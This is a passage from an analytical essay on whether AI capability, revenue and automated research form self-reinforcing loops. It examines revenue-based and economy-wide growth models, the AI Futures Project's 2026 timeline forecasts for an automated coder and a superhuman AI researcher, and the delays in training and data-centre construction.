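The condition depends on how much an extra ECI point increases the budget, but revenue can rise with capability for other reasons. Many customers are still adopting AI for tasks that older models could already do. A bank may take a year to approve an AI system and connect it to its records, so its spending may start in the same quarter that a newer model comes out. Suppose a developer's revenue rose tenfold while its models gained 15 points, but would have risen fivefold with no new model. The better models then doubled revenue, which is 4.6% per point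 and just enough to meet the condition. If revenue would have risen sixfold anyway, the better models account for only 3.4% per point, which is too little. To meet the condition, a little more than a quarter of the observed association between capability and revenue would have to be causal.

Anthropic's rise came partly at competitors' expense. A customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude adds to Anthropic's budget but not to the industry's, so an industry-wide acceleration needs new money. A developer that stopped improving its models would probably lose customers to better ones, so capability could have a large effect on its revenue even when it has little effect on total AI spending.

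Chip prices also complicate the comparison. If every developer's budget grows at once, some of the money only raises prices. Chips also become more powerful per dollar every year for reasons outside the loop, which raises capability even when revenue doesn't grow.

A tenfold rise in revenue also doesn't mean a tenfold rise in the research budget, because serving costs take up part of the money and investors were already supplying most of the budget. Anthropic's operating costs are a better measure of what it could spend. They rose 3.75-fold between 2024 and 2025, while its revenue rose almost twelvefold. At 14 points a year, the rise in costs is about 9% per point. That is still more than 4%, but investors who expected progress anyway may have funded much of it.

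The formula also leaves out delay. A developer may need years to turn revenue into a working data centre, so the sum could exceed 1 long before anyone saw progress accelerate.

These corrections make it doubtful that the loops have passed the threshold, but they don't show that the effect is below 4%. A developer could learn more than revenue charts show by delaying a new model for a random group of business customers and comparing their spending over the next six months with that of customers who got it on time. The developer would have to account for customers who leave for a rival, and the result would still miss customers who sign up only because of the new model.

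### Loops through the whole economy

The same formula gives a much smaller result when Y is national output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the ECI gains 42 points in that time, this is about 0.02% per point, roughly one two-hundredth of the 4% that the worked example requires. So far, a rising share of the economy's investment has financed AI's growth, but that share cannot rise indefinitely.

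Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model what happens if AI starts to do research in many industries in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Progress in one industry helps research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. They call this the technological loop. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

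Links between fields can matter more than either field's own loop. In an invented example, software's own loop has a strength of 0.6 and hardware's has 0.5, so they fall short of 1 by 0.4 and 0.5. Progress in each field also raises progress in the other with an elasticity of 0.5, so the product of the two links is 0.25. This is more than the product of the shortfalls, 0.2, so the two fields accelerate together although neither could alone. Cunningham and colleagues give this test for two connected fields, based on the theory of Davidson and colleagues.

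In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere. Growth became infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result means that under the model's assumptions growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition, because people still set the pace in a field if AI gets stuck on its last few tasks.

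GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, adds the decision about how much to invest. Spending on chips and software raises effective compute, effective compute determines the share of work tasks that AI can do, and automation raises output. The economy then divides that output between consumption and further investment. In the model, building up capital quickly costs extra, which slows the loop. Tasks are also hard to substitute for one another, so those that AI cannot yet do hold back growth.

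With GATE's standard settings, economic growth becomes much faster well before AI can do everything, and the optimal investment in AI is many times more than companies were spending in 2025. This investment result assumes that investors know in advance how much work a given amount of compute will automate. Real investors don't know that, which may explain why they commit money in steps and ask suppliers for guarantees. GATE is therefore more useful for working out what follows from a belief about automation than for predicting how much companies will spend.

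### Using revenue to forecast capability

Some forecasters use revenue to judge how close AI is to a milestone. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading AI developer would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One sign suggested in the discussion of its April forecast, *Q1 2026 timelines update*, was that AI for coding would soon earn more than all software engineers combined.

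In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue to their model. The method works in three steps:

1. Fit an exponential curve that relates the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer.
2. Guess how much that developer will earn when the automated coder arrives.
3. Find the ECI score at which the curve reaches that revenue, and let the model predict when AI will reach the score.

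Suppose the guess is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion, so it would have to grow 15-fold. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, that would take about 17.5 more points, which is 14 months at 15 points a year. If the guess is $300 billion, it would take less than 8 months. Lifland and his co-authors expected growth to slow, so they assumed revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. At sixfold, reaching $1 trillion would take 18 months.

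Linking revenue to the ECI instead of the calendar lets the forecast change if data centres are late or AI speeds up research. The method still leaves out a developer's profit margins and how much compute it reserves for customers, though the AI Futures Project tried to allow for such factors when it chose the growth rate.

It gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months until it reached 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The third method uses METR's time horizon.

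The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three and admitted they might unconsciously have favoured their existing views. Their overall forecasts still differed by more than two years. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland thought modelling data shortages separately would probably make his dates a little later, since the group had assumed that data improves in step with algorithms.

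Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post trusted revenue least of the three. One pointed out that revenue can keep growing through adoption and generous financing even if capability doesn't improve. Another said that competition among several equally good developers could drive prices down while capability rises rapidly. Both are right, so revenue could either overstate or understate progress in capability.

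Revenue is a poor guide to frontier capabilities when a developer doesn't release its best models. Anthropic provides partial evidence of this. Its revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, but METR found that its models' capabilities had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. The models behind much of this growth were still unreleased, so customers could not pay for them.

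### The November forecast

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward on 10 November. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

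In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

None of the simple extrapolations in the update uses revenue. One extends the extra research speed that each ECI point brings, which is the central quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. It implies that this effect must recently have been growing, and that a continued rise would produce the superhuman researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. Letting the effect grow answers one criticism of the constant 9%, but a straight line through so short a record is fragile.

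A 1.7-fold speed-up does not prove that progress has become self-sustaining, which by definition requires acceleration without outside growth in inputs. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up training compute faster, but the company's inputs were still growing. A one-off improvement in AI assistants could also speed up research for a while, but with φ below 1 the boost would fade unless AI kept making researchers more productive.

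The measured speed-up is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3x and 3x, and it warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show much less progress than forecasts based on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in the company's internal work grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, but it suggests that one company's acceleration may not hold across the industry, or may look smaller outside benchmarks. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi thinks shorter forecasts are justified but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher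 arriving in 2027 at under 50%.

### Weeks, months and years

These dates leave little time for new revenue to matter, because some parts of the loop turn much more slowly than others:

| What improves | What has to happen | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Software for experiments or serving | AI or people write, test and install a change | days to weeks |
| The main model | a training run and safety tests | one to several months |
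| Training data | experts make and check tasks, and a model trains on them | months |
| A data centre | builders finish it and install the chips | 1–3 years |

The time for a data centre is based on Epoch AI's estimates, and the other times are rough estimates. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so its core loop could repeat every month or two. Some discoveries are useful before a new model is trained. A faster program, for example, can help with the next day's experiments. But an improvement to training doesn't affect capability until a model has been trained with it. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, the predicted probability of a very fast takeoff fell.

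Data takes longer because people still make and check much of it. AI systems that build good environments could shorten this to weeks. But if the work depends on seeing how a real project turns out, it would still take at least as long as the project.

New data centres take longest. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise 28 points during a two-year construction project, so revenue from a model sold today would buy hardware for models several generations later. Money also does not remove every obstacle to construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

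Developers can speed up this loop by spending money before they earn it. Anthropic did this, so the chips it uses in 2027 will depend largely on what investors expected in 2025 and 2026. Renting chips is even faster, but it is only possible when someone has chips to spare.

The effect of these delays depends on the strength of the core loop. If it stays below 1, each delivery of chips produces a burst of progress that AI's own research amplifies for some months, but the long-run pace still depends on construction and finance. If it passes 1 in 2027, progress could accelerate on the chips already installed, before anything funded by that year's revenue has been built.
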